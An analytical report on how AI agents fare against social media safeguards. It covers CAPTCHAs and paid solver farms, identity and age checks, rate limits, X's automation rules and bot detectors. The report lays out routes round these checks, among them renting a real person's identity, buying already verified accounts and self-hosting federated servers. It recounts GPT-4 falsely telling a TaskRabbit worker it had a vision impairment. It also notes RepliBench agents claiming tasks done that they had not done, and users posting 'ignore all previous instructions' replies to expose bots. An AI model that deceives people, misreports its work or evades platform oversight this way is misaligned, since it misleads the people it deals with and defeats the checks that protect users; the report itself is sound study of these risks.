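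Pass rates on these eight types fell sharply when the simulator also checked how the models reached their answers. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 88.0% to 23.8%, GPT-5.4 from 65.8% to 26.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 71.3% to 45.0%, which moved Claude Opus 4.6 from first to third. On one slider puzzle, its pass rate fell from 98% to 10%.

Newer models do better, at least with suitable software. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) is a follow-up by some of the same researchers, with nine puzzle types and checks of this kind. They ran each model with several agent programs, the software that passes screenshots to the model and carries out its actions. GPT-5.5 passed between 26.7% and 80.0% of the puzzles depending on the program, and Claude Opus 4.8 between 23.3% and 75.6%, so the choice of program changed each model's pass rate about threefold.

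In one set of runs, GPT-5.5 passed about 60 of 90 puzzles using a general-purpose agent program. It answered another 13 correctly but failed them because of the hidden part of the test, so the simulator rejected more than one in six correct answers.

It's hard to say how closely the simulator matches a commercial service. It applies rules that the researchers wrote, and it has no data on an agent's network address or its history on other websites. Commercial services keep their scoring secret and may be stricter or more lenient. The highest scores in the follow-up also came from a program whose designers had helped build the test, so those scores probably overstate how well it would do on an unfamiliar site.

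### What another attempt is worth

Websites often allow several attempts, so even a mediocre solver may be good enough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of its reCAPTCHA v2 trials. If trials were independent, an agent with that pass rate would have an 84% chance (1 − 0.4²) of passing at least once in two trials, and about a 94% chance (1 − 0.4³) in three.

A model that fails a puzzle once is likely to fail it again, so its attempts aren't independent. In *CaptchaArena*, before its final round of training, the small model solved 70.5% of puzzles on a single attempt. If attempts were independent, it would have solved 99.8% within five tries. It actually solved 86.0%, failing about one puzzle in seven on every try.

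After a failure, a real website would normally offer a different puzzle, which helps if the problem was one confusing picture but not if the model can't handle that type of puzzle at all. In Roundtable's trials, Google chose the type, and the models passed at most 2% of the challenges in which an object stretched across squares. At 2%, a model making five independent attempts has less than a 10% chance of passing even one. An agent with a 60% pass rate might therefore get through nearly always on some websites and almost never on others.

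Repeated failure can also make the next attempt harder, because a service that scores behaviour can treat a visitor who fails four picture grids in a row as more likely to be a program than one who fails once. As with bad phone codes, the platform may also block the network address, which would limit the number of attempts for an agent that has only one address.

### Paying people to solve CAPTCHAs

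CAPTCHA farms have sold CAPTCHA solving by people for more than a decade. They employ workers in poorer countries to solve one challenge after another. A customer's program sends a request through an API, and the farm returns the worker's result for the program to submit.

Prices have hardly changed. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2010 study that put the cost of 1,000 solved text CAPTCHAs at about $2, and the farms in their own study charged about $1 to $4 for 1,000 of the newer behavioural CAPTCHAs. Farms also take on tests that show no puzzle, where the service scores the worker's behaviour instead. A hidden score that an agent would fail on its own is therefore less of an obstacle if the agent pays a farm.

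To find out what customers use the farms for, Nguyen and colleagues built software that posed as four workers on two farms and recorded which website each job was for, without solving any. Over 92 days between March and August 2023, it logged 425,257 jobs for 1,417 websites. About 255,000 of these (60%) were for Twitter, which became X that summer, and most of those were attempts to create bot accounts. Other customers wanted concert tickets or visa appointments. The farms' total business must have been much larger, since the software saw only the jobs sent to its four fake workers.

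At the farms' prices, all the Twitter requests in the sample would have cost roughly $250 to $1,000. Human solvers were also cheaper than the AI of the time. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) lists Halligan's running cost as $2.40 per 100 challenges, or $24 per 1,000, which is 6 to 24 times the farm price. Halligan queried a large commercial model many times per puzzle. A trained 9-billion-parameter model can run on a single good graphics card, so the gap has probably narrowed for anyone who solves CAPTCHAs in bulk. For an agent that needs a handful of passes a year, the difference matters little because either route costs a few cents.

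An agent would have much the same trouble buying CAPTCHA solutions as buying phone codes, and none of the benchmarks tests whether it could find and pay a seller itself.

The best-known attempt to have a model recruit a human solver dates from 2023. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested an early version of GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. OpenAI reported in GPT-4's system card, a document describing the model's risks, that the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. The worker asked, apparently as a joke, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 answered that it wasn't and that a vision impairment made the images hard to see, and the worker supplied the solution.

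ARC's researchers did much of the work in this test, although people often retell it as a story about an AI that hired a human on its own initiative. The researchers suggested TaskRabbit, provided the account and carried out the browser actions by hand, following the model's text instructions. GPT-4 wrote the messages, including the false excuse. The test showed that a model could talk a person into helping without anyone scripting the conversation. It did not show that GPT-4 could find a marketplace, open an account, post a job and pay for it, which are the steps that matter for an agent without an operator.

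### What a CAPTCHA still does

Paying a farm to solve CAPTCHAs adds very little to the cost of opening accounts. A solution costs between 0.1 and 0.4 cents, while the average phone code for X or Instagram costs about ten cents. If each account needed one of each, opening 1,000 accounts would cost about $100 for codes and $1 to $4 for CAPTCHA solutions. Buyers routinely get past CAPTCHAs, and harder puzzles would make little difference to them as long as people can still solve the puzzles cheaply.

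An agent that solves CAPTCHAs itself also loses time. In the follow-up to *HLL*, runs with the most successful program averaged 112 seconds for GPT-5.5 and 85 seconds for Claude Opus 4.8, including failed runs. Teoh and colleagues report that people take 3 to 42 seconds on the puzzles in their study. Two minutes matters little to an agent that signs up once, but it adds up for an operation that needs thousands of accounts, and it raises the risk that a challenge expires.

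CAPTCHAs mostly stop simple scripts with no solver, agents whose software can't drag a slider, and agents that keep submitting wrong answers until the site blocks them. It is uncertain how many competent agents they stop on large platforms, because nearly all the measurements come from simulators, collected puzzles or a demonstration page, where a pass doesn't open an account and the site has no reason to suspect the visitor. At a real sign-up form, the agent's phone number, email address or network address might count against it before it attempts the CAPTCHA.

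## Identity documents, face scans and age checks

If an account still looks suspicious after a phone check and a CAPTCHA, the platform can ask the owner for an identity document. An AI agent has no passport, driving licence or face to scan. To pass, it has to invent a person, use a real person's identity without permission, or find someone willing to lend theirs.

### What an identity check compares

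A thorough identity check has three parts. Software examines a picture of the document for signs of forgery. It then compares the photograph on the document with the applicant's face, usually on live video to prevent the applicant from using a picture of someone else. Finally, it looks up the name, date of birth or document number in outside records, such as a government register or a bank's files.

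A cheaper checker may skip the records lookup, or both the lookup and the face check. Without a lookup, an agent may be able to pass with a convincing picture of a card that no government issued. A working lookup stops an invented person however good the pictures are, because there is no entry to find. The table below gives the results expected from how these checks work, not measured rates.

| What the checker examines | Invented person, generated images | Stolen identity | Real person who agrees to help |
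|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a document | Depends on the quality of the image | Probably passes | Passes |
| Document and live face | Also needs convincing live video | Also needs live video of the victim's face | Passes |
| Document, live face and outside records | Fails if the lookup works | As above, and fails if the victim has reported the theft | Passes |

Even the strictest check ties an account to a person only at the moment of the check, so someone could pass it and then hand the account to an agent.

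Age checks require less information than full identity checks. A platform may accept a document, estimate the user's age from a face scan, or infer it from the user's online activity. A face scan used to estimate age doesn't require a name, so it reveals less about the user than a document does. But the platform then has no name to look up, so an invented face should be more likely to pass this check than a full identity check.

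### When platforms ask for proof

Platforms seldom demand identity documents at sign-up, partly because of the cost. Gurley and Allen (2026) interviewed people who had worked on fraud and safety at large platforms for *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity*, a study funded by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. One interviewee estimated that an identity check costs about a dollar, and one estimated that a texted login code costs about half a cent. At those prices, a platform that gains 100 million accounts a year would pay about $100 million for identity checks and $500,000 for texts. These are individual estimates, and a large platform may well negotiate lower prices, but the gap is wide enough to explain much of the platforms' reluctance. Identity checks also put off honest users who worry about privacy.

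Platforms therefore rely more on signals that they already have, such as the network address, device and location. Their possible responses to a suspicious account include asking the owner to verify their identity again, limiting posts and freezing payments. Interviewees warned that repeat identity checks annoy legitimate users when the platform has no clear reason for them. An agent that behaves unremarkably might run an account for a long time without facing such a check.

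Some platforms check identity documents before granting an optional verification badge. By 2025, Meta required a government photo ID for its paid badge, Meta Verified, and LinkedIn gave a free badge to members who passed an optional identity check. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy its blue check mark without X meaningfully verifying who was behind the account. An account can post without any of these badges, although readers may trust it less.

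Advertising brings additional checks. According to Gurley and Allen, platforms often verify advertisers of loans, mortgages, insurance, investments and credit cards, but may check other advertisers only after they have broken a rule or used a feature popular with fraudsters. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to collect and verify the names of the person or company behind a financial advertisement and of whoever paid for it. Australia, India, Taiwan and the United Kingdom have their own rules for financial advertising.

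Interviewees said that, outside finance, platforms don't check advertisers extensively or consistently, because they want buying an advertisement to be easy. They also described ways to get around checks on businesses. A fraudster can register a company in a country with lax standards, and some firms act as intermediaries between businesses and platforms. This is consistent with how easily the StratCom researchers advertised from bought accounts.

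A platform that pays its users needs to know where the money is going, so those users face the identity checks that banks and payment firms make. An agent that neither advertises nor takes a share of revenue avoids the checks for both.

### Australia's under-16 rule

Age laws could make checks far more common, because a platform can't find its under-age users without also assessing the ages of others. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists the ten platforms that the regulator concentrated on, which do not include LinkedIn: Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, Snapchat, X, YouTube, Reddit, Twitch and Kick.

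The platforms told the regulator that they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December, and over 300,000 more by the start of March 2026. These totals don't show that platforms asked many users for proof of age, even though they are large for a country of about 27 million people. eSafety surveyed 898 parents early in 2026. Among those whose child still had an account, the most common explanation, given by 66.8%, was that the platform had not yet asked the child to verify their age. A later eSafety evaluation found that the share of under-16s with an account had fallen from 52.4% to 42.1% by March.

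An agent posing as a person would presumably claim to be an adult, so age checks would hinder it only when platforms question a stated age. *Australia's under-16 social media ban stumbles at the first age check* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a test by people who had helped the government design the age-check system. They opened 50 accounts on nine of the ten platforms, giving the age as 16 each time, and no platform asked for proof. Sixteen is the youngest age the law allows, so any platform that questioned ages at sign-up would have had good reason to question these.

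The testers attribute the absence of checks to the stage before the face scan, when platforms infer a rough age band from a person's general online activity and send only likely minors on to a closer check. A new account has very little activity to judge, and a sign-up test can't show whether a check would have come later. The sample is also small. With no checks in 50 attempts, the true rate at sign-up could still be about 6%, and it could be higher on a single platform, since each received fewer than six accounts on average. Even so, an agent looks likely to avoid closer checks under this system, because an account with a stated age of 35 and posts about mortgages gives an age classifier no reason to flag it, whether a person or an agent writes the posts.

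eSafety found that some platforms let children repeat the same age check until it gave a result of 16 or over. According to AAP's *Probe into tech giants for possible age ban breach*, some children could open a new account straight after losing the old one. An agent whose account failed an age check could presumably have done the same.

These weaknesses may not last. Australia's communications minister, Anika Wells, said in October 2026 that she expected legal action against Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*. The government has doubled the maximum penalty to A$109.2 million (about US$76 million). At a dollar a check, that would pay for checking every resident of Australia more than twice, so routine checks could cost a platform less than one large fine.

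Australia's highest court is hearing two challenges to the country's social media ban for children, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*. One is from a Sydney rights group and the other is from Reddit, which argues that the ban raises issues of privacy and political expression. Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban* reports that the United Kingdom has announced plans for restrictions on under-16s, while France's top court blocked a ban for children under 15.

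Even a strictly enforced age law would stop AI agents only as a side effect. A platform meets its duty once it confirms that an adult is behind an account. The law doesn't require it to check whether that adult has other accounts or lets an AI agent run this one.

### RepliBench and its identity task

The most direct published test of AI agents against an identity check belongs to a study of a different problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute wanted to know whether AI systems could replicate themselves, meaning copy themselves to other computers and keep the copies running without human help. In April 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench*, divided that ability into four parts: getting money and computing power, stealing the model's own files, installing copies on new machines, and keeping them there. They built 20 families of tasks, 86 tasks in all, and tried them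 on five leading models. (The institute's blog post gives 65 tasks and seven models in places.)

The models worked in a closed test environment, mostly with simulated versions of outside services. One task was to sign up for Amazon's cloud service, which included simulated email and text-message verification. According to the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* post, the identity task required an agent to fool a simple checker with a selfie and a matching photo of a made-up identity card.

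The models failed this task completely. They often tried to draw a card from scratch with an image-editing library, but the results were much too simple. Sometimes they used an image generator for the whole card, or generated part of it and edited the rest. The checker was easy to pass by the standards of the table above. It assessed submitted photographs, and since the person on the card didn't exist, an agent could have passed only if the checker didn't consult real records.

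The same models did well on other tasks. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, rent suitable machines and handle cryptocurrency payments, and they had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on the hardest versions of 9.

Those scores use pass@10, a generous measure that counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model needs only about a 6.7% chance of success per attempt to reach 50% (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). Pass@10 is reasonable for renting a server, where a failed attempt does little harm, and it would suit the Australian platforms that let children keep trying. It would be much too generous for an identity check that locks the account after two rejected documents.

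Some failures across the benchmark had little to do with ability. Models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without doing anything, refused once they noticed that the environment was simulated, or skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious. A commercial model may well refuse to forge an identity card. This is less of a problem for an agent running on an open-weight model, because basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, as the AI Security Institute points out in its Frontier AI Trends Report.

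The institute expected the identity result to go out of date quickly because better image generators had come out since the tests, and it predicted that later models would do substantially better. Its newer figures show rapid progress on self-replication in general. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

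Those 11 evaluations cover stealing model files, obtaining computing power, installing copies and keeping them running. They do not appear to include the identity task, which the institute had discussed under making money. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds results from the third quarter of 2025, when the five best models did better at obtaining computing power and money than at the later stages. The institute gives no separate score for the identity task, and a model could do well at obtaining money on average while failing every identity check. The only published result for that task is therefore still the complete failure of early 2025, which is weak evidence about agents in late 2026 because they have far better image tools.

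The institute describes its tasks as simplified versions of real actions and says that even a perfect score would not prove a model could replicate itself in the real world. *SOCK* (2025), a later self-replication benchmark, similarly criticizes earlier tests for under-representing real constraints such as paying for computing. For identity checks, the missing constraints would include live video and records of real people.

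### Generated documents and faces outside the laboratory

Criminals already use generated images to try to pass identity checks. In November 2024, FinCEN, the part of the US Treasury that tracks financial crime, warned that banks were reporting more suspected deepfakes, particularly fraudulent identity documents. Those reports concern people using image tools, so they don't show that an agent could do the whole job, but they make it unlikely that the tools are still the obstacle for agents.

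It is much harder to establish how often such forgeries succeed. Most available figures come from companies that sell identity checks, and they typically count the forgeries that a company's own product caught. A rise in that number could mean more attempts, better detection or a change in customers. The count also leaves out forgeries that passed, so it can't show the success rate. To estimate that rate, researchers would need to submit known forgeries to working checkers and count how many get through, much as Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues tested automated sign-ups.

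Many impersonators copy pictures and text from the person or brand they imitate, and platforms can often find the original. Generated pictures have no original, so Gurley and Allen's interviewees also expected generative AI to help fraudsters make harder-to-detect fake accounts with less effort. The same reasoning applies to an agent that needs a consistent face for its profile.

As generated images improve, checks that look only at pictures become less reliable. Face-based age estimates probably do too, because they rely only on the face. Better images don't defeat a record lookup, because a false card has no matching entry. A platform could therefore add a lookup to catch generated documents, but it would have to collect more personal data and would shut out people whose records are missing or wrong. It would still have to deal with criminals who use real people's identities.

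### Identities that belong to real people

A stolen identity gets past a lookup because the records are genuine. Whoever uses it must still pass the live face scan, and the victim may notice. Many buyers would find it easier to get an account whose owner passed the check long ago.

Gurley and Allen's interviewees described a market in which fraudsters take over accounts that already have a verified badge, a linked payment card or special permissions, and sometimes resell the access. One interviewee gave the example of a local politician who gets approval to run political advertisements and stops using the account after the campaign. Nobody watches the account any more, and its genuine history helps whoever takes it over avoid systems that look for spam from new accounts. An agent that bought such an account would have one that had already passed an identity check.

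The agent would also be buying stolen property, and the platform may notice that the account has changed hands. Interviewees listed a new device, a new country, a changed email address and a sudden change of subject among the usual signs. Platforms think the best outcome is to return the account to its owner, although confirming who that is takes a lot of work. If the platform asks for the identity document again, only the owner can produce it.

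Renting an identity, unlike stealing one, leaves no victim to complain. A willing person passes the check with their own document and face, then hands over the login. Better forgery detection will not catch this, because nothing is forged. Agents can already look for such a person through services like RentAHuman, an errand marketplace. Zhang and colleagues mention it but give no case of an agent using it to pass an identity check.

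The nearest precedent is GPT-4's exchange with the TaskRabbit worker, but lending an identity is a much bigger favour than solving a CAPTCHA, because the lender's name is attached to whatever the account does next. Workers would probably charge far more than the fraction of a cent paid for solving a CAPTCHA, and many would probably refuse. Accounts ready for advertising may hint at the price of inherited trust, since they cost euros where ordinary accounts cost cents, but the StratCom researchers don't say whether anyone had shown a document to open them.

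Even an agent that found and paid the worker without human help would still depend on them. If the platform later repeats the face scan, the same person has to take it, so the worker must remain available and willing for as long as the account exists. The worker could raise the price or use their identity document to claim the account. Renting a phone number creates a similar problem, but phone numbers are much easier to replace.

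### Proof of personhood

Proof-of-personhood schemes try to establish only whether a new user is a real person who hasn't signed up before, without the name that an ordinary identity check reveals. An issuer confirms that someone is human and hasn't already received a credential, then gives them a digital one to keep on their phone. The best-known scheme, World, makes these checks by scanning people's irises with a special device.

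In a well-designed scheme, a person can prove to a website that they hold a valid credential without showing which one. Cryptography turns the credential into a different code for each website. The same person always gets the same code on the same site, so they can't open a hundred accounts there, and a ban stays with them. Two sites that compare codes can't tell which ones belong to the same person. An agent can't obtain a credential for itself because it has no body to present to the issuer. Better image generators wouldn't change that if the issuer examines people face to face.

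Requiring a credential would shut out people who can't get one, along with the agents. These could include people without documents, if the scheme relies on government records, or people who live a day's travel from the nearest scanner, if it relies on iris scans. If large platforms required a credential, the issuer would in effect decide who may speak on them, and an error in its records could lock a person out of every account at once.

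Personhood credentials also raise privacy concerns. Even if the website learns nothing, the issuer has examined the person's documents or body, and users have to trust the issuer to delete what it doesn't need. In an October 2026 opinion piece in *MIT Technology Review*, summarised by Khaama Press, Michal Luria, Aliya Bhatia and danah boyd warn that tougher age checks could force more people to hand over sensitive documents and push young users to less-moderated parts of the internet. A personhood credential could reduce how often people hand over documents if it replaced document checks on many sites, but would increase it if sites asked for both.

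Resale matters most for agents. A person who doesn't use X loses little by selling the right to an account there, and poorer people would have the most reason to sell. An issuer can make this harder by requiring a new face or iris scan at every login, but honest users would then face the scans too. An agent that wants a single account needs only one seller, though the limit of one account per person would still hinder large operations, which would need a seller for each account.

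## Rate limits, automation rules and the detection of automated behaviour

Once an agent has opened an account, the platform can count or examine each post, reply and like it makes. Platforms cap how much an account can do, prohibit some kinds of automation, and run software to detect accounts that nobody is operating by hand.

### How a rate limit works

A platform enforces a rate limit with a counter for each account, program or network address. Every request raises the count, which resets after a fixed period, often 15 minutes. According to X's *Rate limits*, a program that exceeds its limit gets an error until the period ends. The platform's responses include the number of requests left and the reset time, so an agent usually only has to wait. Repeated overuse is riskier, since X lists suspension among the possible penalties.

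Several limits can apply to the same request. Czuryszkiewicz (2026), writing for a company that sells posting software, distinguishes three on X: a limit on each type of request over a short window, a daily cap, and a billing cap. The first two clear with time. The billing cap takes effect when the developer's prepaid credits run out, and only a payment clears it. X can top up the credits automatically from a saved payment method, but not once the balance has reached zero. An agent that runs out of credits must then buy more itself or have a person do it.

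### Published limits and prices

In 2026, X cut its daily limit for unverified accounts from 2,400 posts, including reposts, to 50 original posts and 200 replies. Roboin Blog (2026), a technology blog, traced the change to an edit of X's help page on 15 May. Unverified accounts can also send 500 direct messages and follow 400 new accounts a day. The limits cover the website, the phone app and the API together, so an agent gets no extra allowance by switching between them. Further down, the help page still mentions 2,400 posts a day, which may be the limit for verified accounts or text left over from before the change.

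The API has its own posting limits, and X's pages give different figures for them. One X page lists 200 posts per 15 minutes for each user and 300 per three hours, while the table that Czuryszkiewicz copied in May lists 100 per 15 minutes. The difference hardly matters for an unverified account, which would reach its daily limit of 50 posts long before either figure.

X also charges for the API. Duong (2026), in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*, reports that X replaced two flat rates, $200 and $5,000, with a charge for each request. A post costs $0.015, or $0.20 if it contains a link, and reading someone else's post costs $0.005. Xpoz (2026), a company that sells social media data, found the same prices on 4 October.

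Reddit controls API access mainly through approval. Its *Responsible Builder Policy* requires developers to get explicit permission before they use the API. According to Xpoz, Reddit closed self-service registration in late 2025, and approved non-commercial programs can make 100 requests a minute for free. Data365's *Reddit API Pricing 2026* says that any business use needs a contract, however small the volume. The only public price, about $0.24 per 1,000 requests, dates from 2023.

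Bluesky limits each account to 5,000 points an hour and 35,000 a day. Creating a record, such as a post, like or follow, uses three points, so an account can create at most 1,666 records an hour and 11,666 a day, according to Bluesky's *Rate Limits*. Mastodon is free software run on many separate servers, and each server can set its own limits.

| Platform | Main published limit | Price of the official interface |
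|---|---|---|
| X | 50 original posts and 200 replies a day for an unverified account | $0.015 per post, $0.20 with a link, $0.005 per post read |
| Reddit | 100 requests a minute for each approved program | Free for non-commercial use; about $0.24 per 1,000 requests otherwise (2023) |
| Bluesky | 1,666 new records an hour and 11,666 a day | Free |
| Mastodon | 300 requests per five minutes, by default | Free |

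### One account and two thousand

Suppose an agent on X publishes five posts and twenty replies a day and reads 200 posts by other people. That would be a busy account for a person, but it uses only a tenth of X's separate allowances for posts and replies. Through the API, writing would cost about 38 cents a day (25 × $0.015) and reading $1, or about $41 a month in total. Putting a link in each of the five posts would add about $28 a month. On Bluesky, the same 25 posts and replies plus 50 likes would use 0.6% of the daily limit and cost nothing.

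Someone who wants to publish 100,000 posts a day on X would have needed 42 accounts under the old limit. At 50 posts each, they now need 2,000 unverified accounts. The API charges would come to $1,500 a day, while all 2,000 accounts would cost only about €26 at the average price the StratCom researchers found. But the poster must now keep nearly fifty times as many accounts running, which gives the platform that many more chances to notice that the accounts belong together.

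When Bluesky introduced its points-based rate limits, the company described them as "high enough to affect no human users" but low enough to constrain spammy bots. An agent that posts at a human pace stays under the limits as easily as a person does. An agent that needs only a few accounts can therefore routinely work within rate limits without human help.

### X's rules on automation

A platform can also prohibit automation even when it is slow. In February 2026, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced better detection of AI-run accounts. He warned that "if a human is not tapping on the screen", the account and all associated accounts would probably be suspended, even if the owner was only experimenting. Social Media Today also quotes him advising people with AI agents to hold off connecting them for now, and to use the official API if they couldn't wait.

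X's written policy is narrower than the warning, which, taken literally, would apply to a newspaper that schedules its headlines. X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, allow programs to publish posts through the API for information, entertainment or novelty. They prohibit automation by other means, such as scripting the website, which can lead to permanent suspension. An agent that controls a browser, as all five browser-based products in the index by Staufer and colleagues do, would therefore break X's rules by publishing even one harmless post.

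X restricts automated replies much more than automated posts. A program may reply only to people who have asked for a reply or clearly invited one, for instance by replying to one of the account's own posts, and only once per interaction. Any bot that writes its replies with AI needs X's written approval in advance. The rules also ban automated likes, bulk following and automated posts about trending topics.

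X enforces part of this through its API. According to PiunikaWeb, the API has since February 2026 blocked the kind of automated replies that used to appear seconds after a popular post. The block covers ordinary developers but exempts enterprise customers and public-utility apps. A declared agent on X can therefore publish its own posts and, with approval, answer people who address it, but it can't join strangers' conversations. New accounts often find their first readers in such conversations, so the rule probably keeps an agent from reaching much of its potential audience.

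The policy also requires a declared account to carry an "Automated" label, name its operator in its profile and link to an account that a person manages. An agent with an operator can do all this in a few minutes. An unaided agent has no operator to name and no human-run account to link to, so it can't run a permitted account on X even if it complies with every other rule. It could open a second account and present it as a person's, but that account would be covert, and X could suspend both if it found out. The agent could also pay someone to act as the responsible human, who would then be answerable for whatever the agent posted.

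### Labels and approval elsewhere

Instagram has taken a milder approach to undisclosed AI. On 31 August 2026, it announced that it was renaming its "AI creator" label to "AI-generated profile" and would limit the reach of accounts that feature AI-generated people without using the label. *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* (Clarke, 2026) reports that users had complained about profiles that seemed to show real people but turned out to be synthetic.

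The penalty is a smaller audience, so an agent that ignores the rule may keep its account but lose most of the reason for having one. The rule as announced concerns the person in the pictures, so it doesn't seem to cover an account that posts landscape photographs with captions by a language model, even if no human has touched the account for months. It does cover an invented person's profile that someone runs entirely by hand.

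Reddit's policy obstructs an unaided agent earlier, at the application stage. A person at Reddit decides on each application, and developers must not misrepresent or mask how or why they use Reddit's data. An agent could presumably fill in the form, but it would have to explain who is responsible for the program, and an honest explanation would probably lead to a refusal. A covert agent would avoid the form by using the website, where it would face the same detection as everyone else.

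### Federated networks

Mastodon and Bluesky are built so that no single company has to host every account. On Mastodon, people sign up with one of many independently run servers, and the servers pass posts to each other. Each server's administrator decides who may join and whether to allow bots. If one administrator rejects an agent, it can try another server, and some administrators welcome automated accounts.

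Mastodon's limits are also looser, although they still hinder mass sign-ups. Its *Rate limits* page says that, by default, one network address can create five accounts in half an hour, or 240 a day. *General information*, part of the documentation for the Mastodon.py programming library, says that request limits can differ from server to server.

An agent can also run its own server. As the administrator, it has no phone check, CAPTCHA or approval to pass. It has to pay for a rented computer and normally a domain name, but it can do so without involving any social media company. Bluesky's network allows this too. The company's relay, which collects posts from all the servers and passes them on, initially accepts up to 1,500 events an hour and 10,000 a day from a new server, which is plenty for a single agent, even one that posts often.

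However, a Mastodon administrator can block another server entirely, so that none of its posts reach the administrator's users. Blocking a large server cuts off thousands of people who did nothing wrong, so administrators have reason to hesitate and to ask that server's moderators to deal with the offender. Blocking a server whose only user is a bot cuts off no one else. An agent with its own server therefore has the easiest start but is also the easiest to cut off, although each administrator has to decide separately and some never will block it. On a shared server, the local administrator can suspend the agent, as has already happened to one on Mastodon.

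Bluesky is more centralised in practice because most people read it through the company's app. Bluesky's moderators can hide an account in that app even if another server stores its posts. The account would still exist but would have few readers.

### What detectors look at

Detection software generally uses four kinds of evidence. The first is timing, which covers how often an account acts, at what hours and in what order. One method writes an account's history as a string of letters, with a different letter each for original posts, reposts and replies, and then runs a file-compression algorithm on the string. A repetitive history shrinks more than a varied one, so a large reduction in size suggests a program repeating the same routine.

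Some detectors also examine the content of posts, measuring how predictable each word is to a language model, because generated text tends to use likely words. This works better on long texts than on posts of twenty words. Many people also now use AI to polish their own writing, so a high predictability score doesn't show that an account runs without a person.

A third source is the account's network of contacts. Purchased or automated accounts often follow many people but have few followers, or follow and repost each other in groups. The last source is the device and movement signals that CAPTCHA services score at sign-up, which a platform can keep collecting for as long as the account is in use.

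Outside researchers can usually see the first three but not the device data. Platforms can see all of it but publish almost nothing about how well their detectors work. The published accuracy figures therefore come from outside researchers, who have less information and test on accounts already identified as bots.

### The fox8 botnet and a 98% detector

The best-known group of such accounts is fox8, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that used a language model to write posts, many of them promoting cryptocurrency. Researchers at Indiana University found it in 2023 by searching for phrases such as "as an AI language model", which appeared because the software posted the model's refusals. Botometer, a widely used tool that scores how bot-like an account appears, had failed to distinguish the fox8 accounts from human ones.

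A search of this kind finds only bots that failed to filter out refusals before posting. Nobody knows how many similar networks did filter them out, and those networks are missing from the data that later researchers used to build detectors.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one of these detectors in *TRACE-Bot*. It combines an account's profile, the sequence of its actions and the scores that two AI-text detectors give its posts. It correctly classified 98.46% of the accounts in Fox8-23, which pairs the botnet with 1,140 human accounts, and 97.50% of those in BotSim-24, which comes from a simulated social network.

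The researchers also removed parts of the input to see which ones mattered. The results are more informative than the headline figures.

| Information the detector received | Accuracy on Fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Profile only | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| Everything except the profile | 92.8% | 78.3% |
| AI-text scores only | 82.2% | 79.5% |
| Sequence of actions only | 88.2% | 55.0% |

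The profile alone, which includes the name, biography, follower and post counts, and account creation date, did as well as the full system on one dataset and better on the other. The AI-text scores alone were much weaker, and leaving them out lowered accuracy by less than half a point on Fox8-23 and raised it by about one point on BotSim-24. The sequence of actions was hardly better than guessing on BotSim-24.

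The profile result may depend more on how the dataset was assembled than on how bots differ from people. Fox8-23 takes its human accounts from older collections, three of which date from about 2017 to 2019, judging by their names, whereas the botnet was discovered in 2023. A detector given creation dates could do well by learning that recent accounts are bots. Wang and colleagues don't report a test that rules this out. Treating recent accounts as bots would fail on a live platform, where real people join every day.

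Even if the 98% score is accurate, the detector would wrongly flag many people on a large platform. On Fox8-23, the reported scores imply that it missed 3 of 228 bots and wrongly flagged 4 of 228 humans (about 1.75%). Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts and 10% are bots, which is within the 9–15% range Wang and colleagues cite from an older study of Twitter. At those error rates, the detector would catch nearly all the bots, but it would also flag about 1.6 million people, roughly one in seven of the accounts it flagged. If only 1% were bots, nearly two-thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to people.

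Detection accuracy also varies widely between datasets. LMBot, an earlier detector that Wang and colleagues ran for comparison, classified 89.7% of accounts correctly on Fox8-23 and 48.5% on BotSim-24. TRACE-Bot performed well on both, but the team trained it separately for each dataset and tested it only on accounts from that same dataset. They acknowledge that the work covers only English-language Twitter data, and they did not test the detector on a live platform.

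### When users do the detecting

People sometimes expose a suspected AI account by replying with a command to drop its instructions and do something silly, a tactic described in *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (Day, Jezierska and Woodgate, 2026). In a widely shared screenshot, an account that had been posting Russian propaganda responds with a cupcake recipe. Nobody has verified the screenshot, and the paper doesn't measure how often the tactic works.

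This informal test probably works less often now, since developers train newer models to resist commands hidden in other people's text. Day and colleagues point out that an AI account that passes the test also looks more human than before. Still, an agent that answers strangers, unlike a script that only posts the weather, has to withstand every such attempt, and a single lapse can end up in a screenshot.

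### Tests on live platforms

In 2024, researchers at the University of Notre Dame tested whether eight platforms enforce their bot policies (Facebook, Instagram, Threads, LinkedIn, TikTok, Reddit, Mastodon and X). For *Social Media Bot Policies: Evaluating Passive and Active Enforcement*, they read each platform's policies and then tried to publish a harmless test post from a bot. They succeeded on all eight. Meta's platforms were the hardest and suspended several accounts before an attempt worked, while Reddit, Mastodon and X did very little to stop the bots.

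The test measured whether a bot could get started, and one post is weak evidence of whether the account would have lasted a month. People also built the bots and tried again after each suspension. The models and the platforms have changed since then. X's reply block, its lower posting limit and Bier's warning all came more than a year later.

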